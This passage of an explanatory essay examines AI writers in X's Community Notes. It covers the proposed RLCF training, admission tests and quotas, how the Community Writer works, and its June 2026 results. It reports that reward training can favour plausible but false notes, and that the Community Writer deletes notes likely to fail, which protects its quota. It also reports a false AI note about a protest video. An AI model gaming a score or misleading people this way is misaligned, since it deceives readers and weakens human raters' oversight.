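Li and colleagues also propose using the ratings to train the models that write notes, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). A model would write a note, and a predictor trained on past ratings would estimate how raters with different viewpoints would respond. The system would combine those estimates into an expected helpfulness score, much as the simulated jury does, and use it as a reward, so that over many rounds the model would become more likely to write notes that score well. Supernotes used such a score only to choose among finished drafts.

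The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often relies on a small group of people choosing between pairs of answers. The model learns to produce what they prefer, and agreement between people who usually disagree gets no extra weight. In the earlier example, training on average approval would push a model towards notes like B, which one camp liked, whereas RLCF would push it towards notes like A, which both camps liked.

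RLCF could still share a weakness of RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made evaluators more satisfied with a model's answers, but also made the model use more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. A reward for agreement across camps discourages a model from flattering one side, but it can still reward an incorrect note that sounds right to both.

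The predictor's design could make this worse. The Supernotes predictor uses the text of the post and the note but does not open the links, so it would probably give similar scores to a true note and a false one worded the same way. This does limited harm when the system chooses among summaries of human notes. A model trained against the same predictor for many rounds would have many more chances to find wording that scores well whether or not it is true. Li and colleagues suggest training models to verify sources with outside tools, which would help if the reward depended on the result of that check.

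They give more attention to the risk of blandness. A model that only maximised its predicted score would soon settle on one inoffensive style, so they propose an extra reward for notes that try a new style, framing or line of research. The two rewards would be difficult to balance, because too large a reward for novelty would encourage notes that are merely odd.

Li and colleagues did not train a model with RLCF. The closest system in use is CN Grok, a version of the Grok language model that Baxter's team trained on what people had previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues do not say whether its training reward combined predictions for raters of different viewpoints. They measured how raters received the resulting notes, not the notes' accuracy. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name RLCF, but for training on citations, which reflect popularity among researchers more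 than agreement between opponents.

### From notes to AI alignment

At the end of their paper, Li and colleagues call Community Notes a "potential foundation for pluralistic AI alignment". Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values rather than a single average preference. They imagine a future in which everyone gets their news and answers from a personal AI that caters to their existing beliefs. Notes approved by people with different views could then preserve some common ground.

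Part of this argument is convincing. The public ratings are a large, open record of what people on different sides will accept, which makes them valuable for training an AI. But Community Notes can leave a post without a note when raters disagree, whereas an AI assistant often has to give an answer. If someone asks it whether assisted dying should be legal, a pluralistic answer may need to explain several positions fairly, including some that many raters would reject. Li and colleagues also describe their foundation as "built on human deliberation", although Contributors rate notes individually and don't have to discuss them.

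The method also might not work for AI output that is harder to check. A note is short, has links and concerns a single public post, whereas a long computer program or scientific analysis may contain a mistake that only a few specialists could find. Political opponents have a reason to look for errors in each other's notes, but two engineers with opposite politics can easily miss the same bug.

Li and colleagues make a fairly narrow claim about scalable oversight of systems that may surpass people "in speed or rhetorical fluency". They do not show that ordinary raters could supervise a much more knowledgeable AI. The debate experiments come closer to that situation, and even with two AIs arguing the case, people still chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time on COVID-19 and 42% on unfamiliar science and technology.

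## What happened when AI writers joined Community Notes

On 1 July 2025, the day after Li and colleagues posted their case for AI drafting, X announced a trial of the idea through its AI Note Writer API, which lets developers' programs fetch posts and propose notes. X introduced it with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). New AI writers would start in a test mode and could write only on posts where users had asked for a note, according to BOOM's *AI Joins X's Community Notes, With Human Oversight*. Analytics India Magazine reported that they could not rate other people's notes, which left the decision to people.

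X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. The first AI-written note to appear publicly came from a program built by the developer Nathan Young, who described the program in *World's First AI Community Note*. It used Perplexity, an AI search service, to research a post, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to draft the note. It then opened the cited page to check that the page supported the draft, and dropped notes on posts that were sarcastic or rhetorical. Young added this last filter because earlier versions had produced too many poor notes.

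Young thanked Baxter and Coleman for their support. Baxter is also second of six authors on the September 2026 paper by Miller and colleagues, which describes the API and the Community Writer, the team's own AI writer. The paper does not list individual contributions, so it is unclear which parts he designed.

### Entry tests, feeds and quotas

A new AI writer must pass three tests on its 50 most recent notes before raters see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of them. In the third test, a small language model trained on past ratings predicts whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

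The admission tests are not hard to pass, and none of them checks whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 submitted notes to raters, and only five failed the prediction test. The rest either never submitted 50 test notes or passed and then published nothing.

The API offers posts in four feeds, sorted by how strongly users have signalled that a post needs a note. Users can request one directly or show doubt indirectly, for example by asking Grok under the post whether it is true. Miller and colleagues give these figures for June 2026:

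| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a Helpful human note that the feed covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, strongest demand | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect signal | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

The larger feeds deliver posts sooner, but fewer of those posts deserve a note. Every writer can use the Small feed. The others require at least 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5% and a rejection rate of at most 10%. The XXL feed also requires 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones over the past 90 days.

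The hit rate also determines how many notes a writer may submit each day. The rate is the number of notes rated Helpful minus the number rated Not Helpful, divided by all the notes counted. A writer with 40 Helpful notes, 10 Not Helpful and 150 undecided has a hit rate of (40 − 10) / 200, or 15%. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. The 14-day version of the calculation ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so writers don't lose quota for choosing posts that few people saw.

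AI writers face a stricter standard than people. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% reach Helpful status and 9.0% reach Not Helpful status, for a hit rate (Helpful minus Not Helpful) of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

### How the Community Writer works

The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a Helpful note, based on their content, their authors and how people are engaging with them. In the XXL feed, 17% of posts pass this step. Two language models then research the posts that pass, using the web and X. Grok 4.20 follows detailed instructions, while CN Grok is the version with further training on Community Notes data. Each model writes up to three drafts, or none if it finds no good sources or no need for a note. The system then keeps each model's best draft.

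Several filters then screen the drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures, to avoid repeating a mistake. If the post has an image or video, a third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. A note claiming that a video is old, for instance, must link to a page that shows the same video. Supernotes had no check of this kind, though this one applies only to posts with media.

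Once raters can see a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if it seems likely to fail. This saves raters' time and protects the writer's quota. If the writer in the earlier example had deleted its ten unpopular notes before they were rated Not Helpful, its hit rate would have been 40 / 200, or 20%, and its quota would have gone from 200 notes a day to 500. Any AI writer can delete its notes, but only those with the record required for the XXL feed can see ratings as they arrive.

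### The results for June 2026

Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 of them. About 3,600 reached Helpful status, making up 52% of all notes with that status. The writer submitted 41% of the proposed notes, and its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Much of this efficiency comes from choosing posts well, but some comes from deletion, because a deleted note stops collecting ratings.

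Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to what people do, and they take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. That is probably true of some posts, but the Community Writer was first 60% of the time when it and someone else both proposed a note, so it may also have discouraged people from writing notes they would otherwise have written.

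Other figures suggest that AI has partly replaced human notes. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of notes reaching Helpful status rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before AI writers joined, and late September 2026. X's own AI accounts wrote 55% of Helpful notes in September 2026, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. Everyone else wrote the remaining 45%, which equals about 84% of the old total (0.45 × 1.86). The number of Helpful notes written by people has therefore probably fallen by at least 16%. The comparison is rough, since the number of notes also depends on the news.

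### Are the AI notes better?

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. Both had worked with Baxter on the 2025 proposal, and Bakker had also worked with him on Supernotes. They compared their writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The human notes seemed to do better, with 18.0% reaching Helpful status compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. They also reached that status faster, in a median of 5.9 hours compared with 7.4 for the AI notes.

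But the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write as soon as they saw it. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the penalties in the formula pull the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When an AI note and a human note appeared within an hour of each other, their success rates were also close, at 21.6% and 22.8%.

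The AI notes had a small advantage among people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. These people gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases. Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources and neutral language. They also more often said the AI notes weren't needed, in many cases because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. In their unfavourable ratings, they marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often. The AI notes' advantage seems to have come from sourcing and tone, with no clear gain in accuracy.

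*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found a much larger advantage. Among all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of the human ones. R Street estimated that AI notes received 304 ratings for each note that succeeded, and human notes received 908. It divided all the ratings a group's notes received by the number of notes that succeeded, so the figures include ratings of failed notes and ratings that arrived after a note had already passed. A human note can therefore pass with far fewer than 908 ratings.

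The choice of posts probably explains much of this gap. R Street compared AI notes, which could go only on posts from the feeds, with human notes on any post. In Li and Bakker's sample, where people and AI wrote about the same posts, the human success rate was also 18.0%, twice the rate R Street found for human notes in general. The samples differ in other ways, but users apparently tend to request notes on posts where any competent note has a good chance of succeeding.

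Miller and colleagues' comparison of AI writers has a similar weakness. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, the Community Writer had a slightly higher success rate than the other AI writers, but the team treated those others as one group and did not adjust for the feeds they used or how much they spent. DiResta found that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts reach Helpful status when deleted notes are included, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers.

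### The shortage of raters

DiResta reports that 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings, and that this share has changed little in three years. R Street counted 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a verdict and estimated that 6,193 of them would pass if enough people rated them. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that these notes are as good as the ones that got a verdict. Raters can skip notes they don't find useful, so those with few ratings may well be worse.

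Unnecessary notes make the shortage worse. During R Street's study period, raters marked AI notes as "not needed" 277,282 times, which R Street estimates took about 6,900 hours of volunteer time. In Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk*, the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis reported that a study he co-wrote also found possible signs of fatigue among contributors.

R Street proposes adding AI raters to help sort the queue, with their ratings carrying less weight than human ones. This would save time, but Li and colleagues wanted only people to rate. The Community Writer's filters already do some of this sorting, though they can hold back only the Community Writer's own notes.

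A bad note can do harm while it waits for ratings. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note falsely claiming that a new MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The investigation also found AI drafts that didn't seem to reflect Donald Trump's return to the presidency. Raters kept those from appearing too, which is some evidence that human review catches obvious mistakes.

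### Who runs the AI writers

A few accounts have dominated AI note writing from the start. Zesty Walnut Grackle, the AI account that wrote the "No Kings" note, was the most prolific contributor, human or AI, between September and mid-November 2025, with 1,143 notes, 174 of them rated Helpful. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted eight AI writers in all. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

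At that point, Indicator thought hobbyists and researchers ran these accounts. R Street likewise described the most productive AI writers as small operators, often individuals, and argued against state AI laws partly for their sake. But it acknowledged that it could not identify them. X's public data showed which accounts were AI writers but not who owned them.

The owner became clear only when Baxter's team published its paper and code, and Baxter posted a thread about them. DiResta, who studies election rumours, and Mantzarlis worked out that six accounts running the Community Writer had produced more than 90% of all AI notes in September 2026. They think X has taken back much of the power that Community Notes was supposed to give its users. The team deserves credit for the disclosure, but it came late, given that people are supposed to trust the system because outsiders can check it.

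Miller and colleagues say in their defence that the Community Writer gets no special treatment. It runs separately from the company's internal systems, gets its posts through the public API, and faces the same entry tests, quotas and scoring as every other AI writer. The team has also released the code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, along with a list of the accounts it has used.

This answers the charge that X rigged the rules, but the same rules are easier for X to exploit. The Community Writer submitted about 1,430 notes a day in June, nearly three times the maximum quota for one writer, so it needed several accounts. Outsiders can also run several accounts, as Li and Bakker did, but they have to pay for the models and searches behind each draft. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes the difficulty of running a small AI writer for election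 rumours. Many state and local government websites block automated access. When officials explain an incident on X instead, her program can read the explanation only if she pays for X's API or for Grok.

Another obstacle is that X bans developers from using its API or content to train or fine-tune a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model such as Grok. Taken literally, this would stop an outsider from using posts on X to build an equivalent of CN Grok. Outsiders can still use the released code to study how the Community Writer works, and they can reuse much of it.

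Raters can still block AI notes and often do, since about nine in ten of the notes the Community Writer submits never reach Helpful status. Coleman told Indicator that people value AI notes, citing the growing number that are visible. Users' requests also help determine which posts AI writers see.

But a veto gives raters no control over what the AI leaves out. The Community Writer decides which of the available posts to write about, which facts to mention and which sources to cite. If its wording favoured one political side, the other side's raters would probably reject the notes. But if it avoided a subject altogether, raters would have nothing to reject, and someone else would have to notice the gap and write the note. The remaining human writers are therefore important as a check on X as well as a source of extra notes. Having several strong AI writers run by different people would also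 help, because one writer's omissions can affect thousands of posts.

Contributors have more say over the wording in Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. De and colleagues describe how Grok, X's model, writes a first draft and then revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. Miller and colleagues left these notes out of their June figures, so those figures probably understate X's share of the writing.
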